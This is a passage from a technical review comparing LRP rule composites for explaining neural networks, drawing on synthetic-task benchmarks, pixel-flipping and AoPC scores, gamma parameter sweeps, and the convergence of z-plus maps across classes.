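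They also chose each method's settings on the same questions used to report its score, which favours methods with many variants. The winning LRP configuration kept its lead on the complex questions without further tuning, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the ranking.

A more serious limitation is that the scores don't depend on the sign of relevance. Each pixel has three relevance values, one per colour, which the benchmark combines into one. For LRP, the best mass accuracy came from squaring and summing the three values, and the best rank accuracy came from taking the largest absolute value. Both methods remove the minus signs, so a map that marked the target entirely as evidence against the answer could score perfectly. Squaring also exaggerates how concentrated a map is. If one pixel on the target has a relevance of 3 and one on the background has 1, the target's share is 75%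 before squaring and 90% after.

### Evidence for and against in the same image

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) designed a task in which the sign matters. They wanted to know which methods geoscientists could trust with convolutional networks, which often have to find spatial patterns such as weather fronts. Each 65-by-65-pixel image contains circular and square frames that don't overlap. Pixels in a frame are 1 and all others are 0, and the network has to decide which shape covers more area.

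The correct answer is "squares" if a sum over the image is positive, where each pixel of a square frame adds 1 and each pixel of a circular frame subtracts 1. With a blank image as the reference, the true explanation of a "squares" prediction is therefore +1 on the pixels of square frames, −1 on the pixels of circular frames and 0 elsewhere. The network had three convolutional and three dense layers and classified slightly over 99% of the test images correctly.

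Mamalakis and colleagues measured the correlation between each heatmap and the ground truth. Their composite used LRP-0 in the dense layers and z-plus in the convolutional layers, which is nearly identical to EpsilonPlus with Zennit's default epsilon. A second version added the flat rule in the first layer, as in EpsilonPlusFlat.

| Rules | Correlation with the ground truth | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
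| Uniform z-plus | 0.1–0.2 | gives all frames the same sign |
| Uniform LRP-0 | 0.5–0.6 | noisy |
| Composite | 0.8–0.9 | gives no relevance to pixels with a value of 0 |
| Composite with flat | about 0.7 | coarse |

These figures are for individual example images. Mamalakis and colleagues also calculated the correlations for many images and reported that the composite was again best and uniform z-plus again worst, but they did not publish the distribution.

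The z-plus result clearly matches what the formula predicts. In the first example, two squares cover 270 pixels and a circle covers 180. The z-plus map highlighted all three frames and left the rest of the image blank, but it marked the circle as evidence for "squares". A map with a value of 1 on every frame pixel would have a correlation of 0.19 with the ground truth in this example, and 0.14 in the second, which has 342 circle pixels and 255 square pixels. The missing signs alone can therefore explain scores of 0.1 to 0.2.

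The z-plus rule marks counterevidence as support, which is worse than being unable to show negative evidence. If the map in the first example had left the circle blank, its correlation would have been about 0.79, close to the composite's. Instead, the circle's pixels receive positive relevance through any neuron they help to activate, and the early layers probably respond to edges of both shapes.

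The sign of a z-plus map depends only on the sign of the score it starts from. In the second example, Mamalakis and colleagues also explained the rejected class, "squares", which had a negative raw score. The map therefore gave negative relevance to all the frames, including the squares that had raised the score.

LRP-0 mostly gave the correct signs but noisy values within the frames, even in this fairly shallow network. In the composite, LRP-0 in the dense layers separated the evidence for and against, and z-plus then carried each sign down to the pixels without adding much noise. The flat rule kept the signs correct but located the relevance less precisely, which lowered the correlation.

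The signs in the ground truth are more certain than the amounts. A network that reliably solves this task has to compare the number of circles with the number of squares, but it need not weight every pixel equally. It might give more weight to the corners of the squares, and an accurate map would then have a correlation below 1. The gap between 0.2 and 0.8 is too large to dismiss for this reason, but the gap between the two composites is less certain.

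### Inputs that are zero or negative

The composite's high score partly depends on how the researchers encoded the images. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frames became 0 and the background became −1, and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate:

$$\sum_i w_{ij}(x_i - 1) + \Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\Big) = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i + b_j$$

Every neuron's activation stayed the same, and so did the prediction. But LRP-0, z-plus and the composite now gave the frames no relevance and highlighted the pixels around their edges. All three multiply by the pixel value at the input, and for the frames that value was now 0. Training a new network on the shifted images produced similar maps.

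Only the composite with the flat rule gave the same kind of map as before, because the flat rule ignores pixel values. This is the best evidence in these studies for using a special rule at the input. The same problem can arise when geoscientists convert temperatures from kelvin to Celsius, and it also affects normalized photographs.

The study did not include the box rule, but the rule's formula would also pass this test. The formula depends only on the distances between a pixel and its lowest and highest possible values, which stay the same if the user shifts the bounds along with the image. The box rule would have a different drawback here, because it can give relevance to blank pixels beside a frame through negative weights.

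Mamalakis and colleagues found no method that was best in every respect. For convolutional networks, they favored the two composites and Deep SHAP, a method based on game theory, over the alternatives. They considered the flat version unsuitable when users need precise locations. They also advised comparing several methods whose weaknesses are known and explaining rejected classes as well as the predicted one.

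Negative inputs caused a different problem in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*. The researchers wanted to find disease-related genes in a network of interacting proteins, and first tested the explanation methods on small artificial graphs. Each graph has 8 to 12 nodes with one value each, and a few signal nodes determine the class. In the hub task, the values of a central node and its neighbours are strongly raised in one class and strongly lowered in the other. The pathway task uses a connected group of five signal nodes, and the cascade task uses a chain of five with increasing strength. In the needle task, a single node determines the class.

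The network had three graph convolution layers, which update each node from its neighbours, followed by averaging and a linear classifier. The researchers compared four uniform rules on one fixed model per task. The table gives the share of absolute relevance on the signal nodes.

| Task | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Pathway | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
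| Cascade | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Needle | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

In the first three tasks, epsilon and gamma always gave the most relevance to a signal node, while the other two rules did so only about 60% of the time. An even spread would put 0.42 of the relevance on the signal nodes in the pathway and cascade tasks, and z-plus did not do much better. Gamma did slightly better than epsilon in every task. The researchers recommended both rules for structured signals and used epsilon in the rest of their work.

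The z-plus result is weaker evidence about the rule than it seems, because this study used a variant that first sets negative inputs and negative weights to zero. The usual definition keeps every positive contribution, including the product of a negative input and a negative weight. A node with a value of −2 and a weight of −0.5 contributes +1 and should receive relevance, but the variant gives it none. In graphs where the class lowers the signal, the variant therefore assigns no relevance to the signal nodes.

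Scores just under 0.6 are about what one would expect from a rule that works well on the graphs with raised signals and fails on the rest. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the two definitions differ only at the input layer. The usual z-plus, or a suitable input rule, might have done much better. The modified rule failed here by missing evidence for the class, whereas z-plus failed in the test with circles and squares by giving positive relevance to evidence against the class.

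The needle task mainly shows what happens when the assumption that the model has learned the task fails. Here, the network classified only 80% of the test graphs correctly, and the epsilon rule put 0.16 of the relevance on the decisive node. In a separate experiment on the same task, the researchers reported perfect accuracy, and the epsilon rule put 0.65 of the relevance on that node. The task and the rule were the same, so the low score probably reflects a poorly trained network, and it is not good evidence that LRP can't find a single important input.

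### Which task features favour which rules

The results for z-plus conflict partly because the tests use different measures. In the frames example, the z-plus map put all the relevance on frames and none on the background. With all the frames as the mask, that map would have a mass accuracy of 1, yet its correlation with the signed ground truth was under 0.2. CLEVR-XAI can't detect this fault because it discards the signs. If users need to know whether a region raised or lowered the score, the frames task is the more relevant test, and a composite did much better on it than uniform z-plus.

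Images with several objects do not necessarily require a composite. Composites outperformed uniform rules by a wide margin in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' test on photographs with several kinds of object, but a single rule in all the hidden layers was enough for CLEVR-XAI scenes, which also contain several objects.

A likely reason is that the networks select the relevant object at different points. An ordinary classifier computes the same activations whether the user wants an explanation for the dog or the cat. The two explanations differ only in the output neuron they start from, so the rules near the output have to separate the evidence for each class. In the Relation Network, the question enters before the fully connected layers, so a different question changes the activations. Z-plus follows strong activations, so it can find the right object even if its map depends little on the output.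 This fits Sixt and Landgraf's observation that the z-plus map changed with the question but not with the answer being explained.

Depth mostly affects LRP-0 and epsilon with a small constant. When applied to every layer, both rules did well in the graph network, which has four layers with weights. LRP-0 was noticeably noisy in the six-layer network for frames, and epsilon did very poorly in the Relation Network, which has eleven layers with weights between the pixels and the answer.

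Mamalakis and colleagues also tested a ten-layer network that counts atmospheric rivers, long bands of water vapour, in climate simulations. The LRP-0 map was too noisy to interpret, while the composite highlighted wind patterns near the rivers that experts had marked. The network was right only 62% of the time, and nobody knows the true explanation of its predictions, so the maps can only be compared visually. The pattern across the four networks is consistent with gradient shattering, but the networks also differ in their tasks, data and architecture.

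A uniform epsilon or gamma rule is therefore a reasonable choice for a shallow network, even when the inputs can be negative. Z-plus with box at the input suits a network like CLEVR-XAI's if the user only wants to locate the relevant object. For a deeper classifier with evidence for and against its decision, the frames results support using LRP-0 near the output and z-plus below it, with a special rule at the input if zero is a meaningful value. None of the three studies tested gamma in a convolutional network, so they don't show whether EpsilonGammaBox would do better or worse than EpsilonPlusFlat on the same images.

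## Pixel-flipping and other perturbation tests

Unlike tests on artificial tasks, perturbation tests don't need a known correct answer, so they can be used on the photographs that most users want explained. The tester changes the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highly, runs the network again and records how much the output falls. If covering the lamp post in the castle photograph lowers the score for "castle", the network was using the lamp post, even if a person wouldn't have expected it to.

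### How the test works

The original version is pixel-flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced along with LRP. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for one class and rank the pixels by relevance, from the most positive to the most negative.
2. Replace the top pixel with an uninformative value and record the network's output for the class.
3. Leave that pixel as it is, replace the next one, and continue for a fixed number of steps.
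4. Summarize the resulting curve in one number.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a paper on the uncertainty of LRP explanations, sets pixels to zero or random values, starting with the most relevant. A steeper fall in the network's output score indicates a better explanation, because the highest-ranked pixels should be the ones the output depends on most.

In 2017, Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test from single pixels to larger regions in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*. Using regions takes much less computation. Replacing a 224 by 224 pixel photograph takes 50,176 steps pixel by pixel, but only 196 in blocks of 16 by 16. Their experiments used uniform LRP rules, so the results can't show whether a composite does better.

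The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AoPC), the average fall in output over all steps, including step zero:

$$\text{AoPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the total number of replacements. Some papers instead report the area under the curve, where lower is better. If both measures are averages over the same steps, they add up to the original output, so they rank heatmaps identically.

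Suppose a photograph shows a dog on grass next to a cat, and the network gives "dog" a score of 10. The dog's head contributes 6, its body 3, the grass 2 and the cat −1. For simplicity, assume that the contributions add up and that a replaced region contributes nothing. One rule ranks the regions correctly, while the other counts the cat as support for "dog" and ranks it second.

| Regions replaced | Head, body, grass, cat | Head, cat, body, grass |
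|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AoPC | 7.2 | 5.8 |

The second rule loses points at the second step because covering the cat raises the score. Pixel-flipping can therefore detect when a rule marks counterevidence as support, as z-plus did in the test with circles and squares.

This version removes the most relevant regions first. The opposite version removes the least relevant regions first, and the output should stay high for as long as possible. Its scores are 10, 11, 9, 6 and 0 for the first rule and 10, 8, 5, 6 and 0 for the second. The averages are again 7.2 and 5.8, and the two versions always agree in this way in a purely additive network.

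The two removal orders can disagree in a real network, which often has more evidence than it needs. Suppose the score stays at 10 as long as either the head or the body is visible and falls to 0 once both are gone. Removing the most relevant regions first still favours the correct ranking, because the score falls at the second step instead of the third. Removing the least relevant regions first gives a tie, because the head goes last under both rankings.

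Both versions use only the regions' relevance ranking. A heatmap that gave the head 100 times as much relevance as the body would get the same result as one that gave it twice as much. The tests therefore can't show whether a region's total relevance is a fair share of the score. Relevance lost to epsilon affects the result only if the loss changes the ranking.

### Presets against uniform z-plus

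Few researchers have compared composites with uniform rules in this way. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, uses pixel-flipping with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but it treats LRP as a single method and compares it with occlusion and Integrated Gradients. The comparison helps someone choose between explanation methods, but not between LRP rules.

The main direct comparison comes from Pahde and colleagues, who ran a perturbation test alongside their localization tests. They replaced regions of each image with a blurred version, using up to 640 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes, and repeated the test on Pascal VOC 2012. These are the AoPC scores after canonization for most of the networks they tested, where higher scores are better.

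| Data and network | Uniform z-plus | EpsilonPlus | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| VOC, VGG-16 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| VOC, ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VOC, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
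| VOC, EfficientNet-B4 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

EpsilonPlus beats uniform z-plus in eight of the nine rows, by 0.01 to 0.04. The results have no standard errors, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise or rounding. But the direction is consistent enough to count as modest evidence for the preset.

The two configurations also differ only in their dense layers, of which VGG-16 has three and ResNet-18 has one. Both use z-plus in every convolutional layer, but EpsilonPlus uses the epsilon rule in the dense layers. A plausible reason for the gain is that the epsilon rule lets evidence against the class enter the backward pass near the output, whereas uniform z-plus excludes it.

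EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 is less dependable. It does better than uniform z-plus in five rows and ties in one, but does worse in all three EfficientNet rows, by 0.05 to 0.07. Neither preset improves on uniform z-plus by more than 0.05 in any row. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 also located objects poorly on EfficientNet-B0, so both perturbation and localization tests are evidence against using it on EfficientNets.

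For VGG-16, perturbation and localization tests rank the LRP variants differently. On ImageNet, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 put 77% of its relevance inside the bounding boxes, against 71% for EpsilonPlus and 70% for uniform z-plus. Yet EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 and EpsilonPlus have the same AoPC, and both score better than uniform z-plus. The extra relevance that α = 2 puts on the object doesn't seem to improve the ranking of the input features the network relies on, while EpsilonPlus improves that ranking over uniform z-plus with almost no gain in localization. This is a good reason not to treat a localization score as a measure of faithfulness.

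Canonization again matters as much as the rules. On DenseNet-121, it raises the AoPC of uniform z-plus from 0.15 to 0.31 and that of EpsilonPlus from 0.26 to 0.33, so most of EpsilonPlus's apparent advantage without canonization came from batch normalization layers that the rules didn't fit. On EfficientNet-B0, canonization lowers the ImageNet score of EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 from 0.29 to 0.20. Uniform z-plus scores 0.24 on that network without canonization, so someone who skipped this step would conclude that the preset beats the uniform rule.

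Pahde and colleagues also tested a Relation Network on CLEVR-XAI, comparing uniform z-plus with a composite that differs only in using the box rule at the input. After canonization, the composite scored 0.52 against 0.51 for uniform z-plus on simple questions, and 0.46 against 0.45 on complex ones. The box rule also raised mass accuracy from 0.70 to 0.83 on the simple questions. It clearly moved relevance onto the target object, but it hardly improved how well the relevance scores identified regions whose removal affected the output.

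None of these image-classifier results covers EpsilonPlusFlat, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat or EpsilonGammaBox. The comparison also omits uniform LRP-0 and epsilon, so it doesn't measure how much a preset improves on the rule that composites were mainly meant to replace.

### Searching for gamma by depth

Pahde and colleagues' search over γ in VGG-13 comes closest to testing EpsilonGammaBox. High γ values near the input also appeared to improve AoPC, but the best value for this metric depended strongly on whether they had canonized the network.

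Six of the 1,296 combinations searched for the canonized network are uniform rules, which use the same γ in all four groups of layers. One of the six sets γ to 0 everywhere, which is LRP-0. The published curves can't show how these six rank among the other 1,290, because each point fixes γ in one group and averages over all the settings of the other three.

An average can also hide an interaction between layers. Suppose a high γ near the input works very well if γ is 0 in the dense layers, and poorly otherwise. The curve for the lower layers would show only a moderate benefit, and a user who chose the best value for each group separately could miss the best combination. The search is therefore stronger evidence for a higher γ near the input than for any full combination of γ values.

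### The 2026 sweep of beta and gamma

In the supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (CVPR 2026), Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan varied β in the alpha-beta rule and γ in the gamma rule on ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the vision transformer SwinV2-T. They plotted each model's output as the most relevant image regions were removed, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images.

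Faithfulness fell when β was too high and when γ was too low. Both settings move the rule away from z-plus, since the alpha-beta rule becomes z-plus at β = 0 and the gamma rule approaches it as γ grows. On this test, a rule that gives inhibiting inputs a lot of weight can therefore do worse than one that nearly ignores them. The curves compare suitable settings with extreme ones, so they don't establish that β = 0 beats β = 1, the value in EpsilonAlpha2Beta1.

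The supplement also shows maps for one photograph that SwinV2-T classified as a tricycle. It describes γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. Zennit's default for EpsilonGammaBox is 0.25, or 1/4,000 of the latter value. The two values are comparable only if they refer to the same formula, which still has to be checked.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Binder and colleagues define the rule with contributions instead of weights:

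$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_j \left( z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^{+} \right)} R_k$$

The earlier formula, which Pahde and colleagues also give in their Zennit-based study, strengthens positive weights. The two formulas are identical, with γ on the same scale, as long as no activation is negative. Activations in SwinV2-T can be negative, so its γ of 1,000 cannot be compared directly with a default for ReLU classifiers.

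The size of the number is less strange than it looks. For the neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3 and a relevance of 2, the rule gives these shares:

| γ | A (contributes 4) | B (contributes 1) | C (contributes −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.08 | 0.77 | −1.85 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 | 0.40 | −0.001 |

At this neuron, γ = 10 is already close to z-plus, and raising it to 1,000 changes little. The large values matter at neurons where the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones. Binder and colleagues' analysis requires γ to be above 1 and large enough to satisfy

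$$\gamma^{-1/2} N < P$$

at every neuron with some positive input, where $P$ is the sum of the positive contributions and $N$ is the combined size of the negative ones. With γ = 10, $N$ can be up to about 3.2 times $P$. With γ = 1,000, it can be up to about 32 times $P$. Without such a condition the denominator can come close to zero, and the shares become enormous.

This can't happen in a plain ReLU network without biases. Only active neurons receive relevance, and a neuron is active only if $P$ exceeds $N$, so increasing $P$ moves the denominator further from zero. This helps explain why γ = 0.25 can give a clean map on VGG-16.

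In a residual network, a neuron with a negative total can still receive relevance, even if the network uses ReLU, because the last convolutional layer in a block feeds an addition with no ReLU in between. Suppose such a neuron has contributions of 4 and −5.1 and a relevance of −1.1, equal to its total. LRP-0 assigns shares of 4 and −5.1. With γ = 0.25, the contributions count as 5 and −5.1, so their sum, which is the denominator, is only −0.1, and the shares become 55 and −56.1. With γ = 1,000, the shares are about −1.1 and 0.001.

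A low γ can therefore be worse than LRP-0 at such a neuron, which may partly explain why ResNet-50 also needed a higher value. The generalized gamma rule avoids the problem by strengthening contributions with the same sign as the total. With γ = 0.25, it gives shares of about 1.9 and −3.0. Users of EpsilonGammaBox on a network with skip connections need to know which formula their software applies before deciding that 0.25 is too low.

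The sweep also doesn't test the preset, because it applies one rule throughout the network, whereas EpsilonGammaBox uses gamma only in the convolutional layers after the first. A γ that is too low when used in every layer might be fine when epsilon handles the dense layers and the box rule handles the pixels. The result is still a reason to check 0.25 before using it on a new architecture.

### What a wider search can find

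Presets are fixed, but each layer of a network could have its own parameter. *EVO-LRP* gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement a preset might leave. The researchers tuned one rule on VGG-16 using 64 ImageNet images and an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly samples settings and keeps those that do well. The rule was the same in every layer, but its parameter could differ.

Their faithfulness measure is also a perturbation test. It masks sets of pixels and correlates each set's total relevance with the network's output. Uniform LRP-0 scored 0.086, and the tuned alpha-beta rule scored 1.46.

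The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but it reports 1.46 for the tuned rule and 2.24 for LIME, another explanation method. The software presumably computed something else. If it computed the same thing for every method, the tuned rule did much better than LRP-0, but the ratio of 17 has no clear meaning because the scale is unknown.

The tuned epsilon rule raises another doubt because it scored 0.058, less than LRP-0, even though it becomes LRP-0 as ε approaches zero. A search that optimized faithfulness and could choose a very small ε should have roughly matched LRP-0 or beaten it. Either the search range excluded such values, the algorithm missed them, or the reported settings came from a search that optimized something else.

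The researchers compared their tuned rules with LRP-0 but not with any toolkit preset. Their results suggest that layer-by-layer tuning can change a heatmap's score a great deal, but they don't show how much of that gain EpsilonPlus would already provide. Tuning also makes the score weaker evidence, because a rule selected for a high perturbation score will have one even if part of it comes from quirks of the test.

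### How the replacement affects the ranking

In a perturbation test, the researcher has to replace the pixels in a region with other values, because the network needs a value for every pixel. The choice of replacement affects which rule looks best.

Replacing pixels with the mean colour removes detail but leaves hard edges around each region. Blurring produces softer edges but preserves rough colours and shapes, so the output of a network that recognizes a goldfish by its orange colour may barely change. The 2020 review used inpainting, which fills each removed region to match its surroundings. The result looks more natural, but if only a dog's ear is missing, the algorithm may fill the gap with fur and restore some of the evidence for a dog.

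A case with two pixels shows how this can reverse a ranking. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* proves that in a linear model without a bias, setting one pixel to zero changes the score by exactly that pixel's share under LRP-0. LRP-0 is therefore the ideal rule for such a model if the replacement is zero. It need not be ideal for other replacements. Let P and Q be pixels between −1 (black) and 1 (white), in a model that multiplies each by its weight and adds the results:

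| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight | 5 | 2 |
| Contribution, which LRP-0 uses | 0 | 1.6 |
| Numerator in the box rule | 5 | 3.6 |
| Fall in score if replaced with mid-grey (0) | 0 | 1.6 |
| Fall in score if replaced with black (−1) | 5 | 3.6 |

LRP-0 ranks Q first and the box rule ranks P first. LRP-0 scores better when the replacement is grey, and the box rule scores better when it is black. Neither ranking misrepresents the model, because the two rules measure each pixel against different reference values. The rule whose reference matches the replacement scores better, so a comparison of input rules that uses only one replacement may mostly reflect which reference matches it.

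The evidence that the replacement matters for the presets is indirect. Pahde and colleagues used blur for all their AoPC scores, so it is unclear whether EpsilonPlus would keep its lead with grey or inpainted regions. They also ran a second perturbation test on VOC, using a correlation measure like the one in *EVO-LRP*. This measure replaces random sets of pixels with a baseline value. On VGG-16 after canonization, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 had the highest AoPC of the three configurations (0.27) but the lowest correlation (0.03, against 0.04 for uniform z-plus and 0.05 for EpsilonPlus).

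The reversal shows that two perturbation tests can disagree about the same heatmaps. The replacement may not be the cause, because the tests also select pixels differently. The correlations are also so close to zero that they are weak evidence for any ranking. Pahde and colleagues attribute the low values to the networks' robustness to small changes, and had already made the changes larger for VOC than for ImageNet. Small changes look natural but barely affect the output, and changes large enough to affect it produce images unlike any photograph.

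### The objection that altered images are unnatural

A more general objection is that researchers train these networks on ordinary photographs, not on photographs with forty grey squares in them. The network's output may fall because the squares differ from the training images, rather than because they cover evidence the network needs. In that case, the fall is weak evidence of what the network used in the original image.

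The usual reply is that every heatmap in a comparison is tested with the same kind of replacement. An artefact that affects all heatmaps equally changes their scores but not their order. In the dog example, if each replaced region lowered the score by one extra point, the AoPC of both rankings would rise by 2, to 9.2 and 7.8, and the correct ranking would still have the higher AoPC.

This works only if the artefact doesn't depend on where the replaced pixels are, and LRP rules produce maps with very different textures. Uniform LRP-0 on VGG-16 scatters its highest values across the image, whereas z-plus groups them together. Replacing 1,000 scattered pixels with grey adds speckle to the whole photograph, which might confuse the network even though a person could still recognise the subject. Replacing 1,000 adjacent pixels hides only one part. Blurring could have the opposite effect, since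 it would barely change an isolated pixel that resembles its neighbours. Replacing larger regions reduces this problem, because the test then removes blocks of the same shape for every heatmap, but it also hides differences in fine detail between the rules.

A stronger reply is to run the test in both orders, removing the most relevant regions first in one run and the least relevant first in the other. If strange-looking images lower the output, they make a heatmap look better in the first run and worse in the second. A rule that beats another in both runs is therefore unlikely to do so only because of artefacts. Removing regions in random order is a useful control because it shows how far the output falls when the ranking contains no information. Pahde and colleagues' AoPC scores come only from removing the most relevant regions first, so the small lead of EpsilonPlus over uniform z-plus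 has not been tested in both orders.

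## Noise, and dependence on class and weights

Perturbation tests score the map of one image for one class. They don't show whether the map would stay much the same if the image changed slightly, or whether it would differ for another class or another network. People who call a map "clean" or "noisy" may mean any of these properties, and a rule that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Three properties and how to measure them

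A map is smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar relevance. A simple measure is the average absolute difference between neighbours, divided by the average absolute relevance. A row of pixels with relevances of 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 0, while a row with 2, −2, 2 and −2 scores 2. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe complexity tests as favouring sparse maps that are easy to understand. A map with equal relevance on every pixel is perfectly smooth but not sparse. So although EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 gave the sparsest VGG-16 maps in Pahde and colleagues' comparison, its maps weren't necessarily the smoothest.

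A map is stable if a small change to the image changes it only a little. If $R(x)$ is the map for an image $x$ and $x'$ is a slightly altered copy, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert R(x') - R(x) \rVert}{\lVert R(x) \rVert}$$

In the toy network used earlier to illustrate gradient shattering, raising $x_2$ from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the score by 7%. The shares change by 73% with LRP-0 in both layers. They change by about 15% if epsilon or gamma replaces LRP-0 in the lower layer, and by 5% if z-plus does.

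The third property is how much a map depends on the explained class and the learned weights. Researchers can measure it by comparing the maps for two classes, or the maps before and after replacing some of the weights. They can use cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two maps differ only by a positive scale factor. They can also use rank correlation or the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch. A value near 1 on any of these measures means that the map hardly depends on the class or the replaced weights.

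A map's noise and stability need to be measured separately from its dependence on class and weights. An edge detector produces clean maps that barely change when the image changes slightly, but they are the same for every class because the detector doesn't use the network. A random number generator produces noisy, unstable maps that differ between classes only because they differ every time.

### Why long chains of z-plus lose the class

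In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why z-plus maps resemble the edge detector's output. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance from the layer above by a matrix. Each column of the matrix contains the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below, and under z-plus no share is negative.

Suppose a "cat" neuron sends 80% of its relevance to one lower neuron and 20% to another, while a "dog" neuron sends them 30% and 70%. If every layer divides relevance in these proportions, the combined matrices after one, two, four and ten layers are

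$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.45 \\ 0.30 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & 0.563 \\ 0.375 & 0.438 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.600 & 0.599 \\ 0.400 & 0.401 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left column is the map for "cat" and the right column is the map for "dog". The difference between them halves at every layer, and after ten layers the two maps are practically the same.

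A matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single column $c$ has rank 1 and can be written as $C = c\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any starting relevance $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, the same map $c$ times a number. The class can then affect only the map's strength and overall sign, and the strength disappears when software scales the colours.

The columns approach each other because the shares aren't negative, so each new column is a mixture of the old ones and lies between them. With negative shares, a new column can lie outside the old ones. Weights of 2 and −1, for example, combine the first two columns into 2 × (0.8, 0.2) − (0.3, 0.7) = (1.3, −0.3), which is further from the "dog" column than the "cat" column was.

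The theorem covers an infinite product of non-negative matrices and excludes some cases, such as matrices that tend to a limit with two orthogonal columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated random matrices with sizes based on VGG-16. Non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns were identical up to rounding error.

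Convolutional layers converge more slowly. Two neurons at distant positions cover separate patches, so their columns share no non-zero entries and are orthogonal. Relevance mixes within each patch first and spreads across the image only as the patches overlap in later steps of the backward pass.

### The measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers and propagated these downwards. They did this five times for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, using different random numbers each time, and calculated the cosine similarity between the results at each lower layer.

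Most of the methods that modify the gradient reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Z-plus was among the fastest to converge. Even in a small six-layer network, its median similarity was above 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although it has negative shares. LRP-0 did not converge, as expected from its equivalence to Gradient×Input.

Raising α and β to 5 and 4 made the maps converge less on VGG-16 but also made them noisier. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged considerably. The noise is understandable because a neuron with inputs of both signs turns each unit of relevance into 5 positive units and 4 negative ones, so the absolute total can grow up to ninefold at every layer.

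DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, was the only other modified method that didn't converge. Its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the lack of interaction causes the convergence.

They also compared each map for the correct class with one for a random class, this time without altering the relevance inside the network. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one VGG-16 example, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" look identical. Gibaru and Nyiri similarly found later that z-plus ranks pixels almost identically for the top two classes.

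Z-plus can still be useful despite losing class information. Sixt and colleagues note that this loss may not matter much for applications such as explaining signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps as showing the input information used in a decision, instead of a score for each input. Using a z-plus map this way is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that each pixel's relevance is its share of the class score.

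### What the dense layers of a composite can restore

Sixt and colleagues also tested two composites, which are practically EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 with LRP-0 in the dense layers.

On VGG-16, relevance did not converge in the dense layers, but it started to converge as soon as it reached the convolutional layers. The cosine similarity in the convolutional layers compares the channels at each position separately, so it can be close to 1 even if one part of the image gets much more relevance than another. The dense layers can therefore still determine which parts of the image the map emphasizes, but they have much less influence on which details it highlights within each part.

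Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right. For "dog", the dense layers might assign 5 units of relevance to the left side and −1 to the right, and for "cat" they might swap these values. If the convolutional layers always send 60% of a side's relevance to the animal's ears and 40% to its coat, then in the map for "dog" the dog's ears get 3 and its coat gets 2, while the cat's ears get −0.6 and its coat gets −0.4. The map for "cat" swaps the two animals' values, so a user can tell which animal supports which class.

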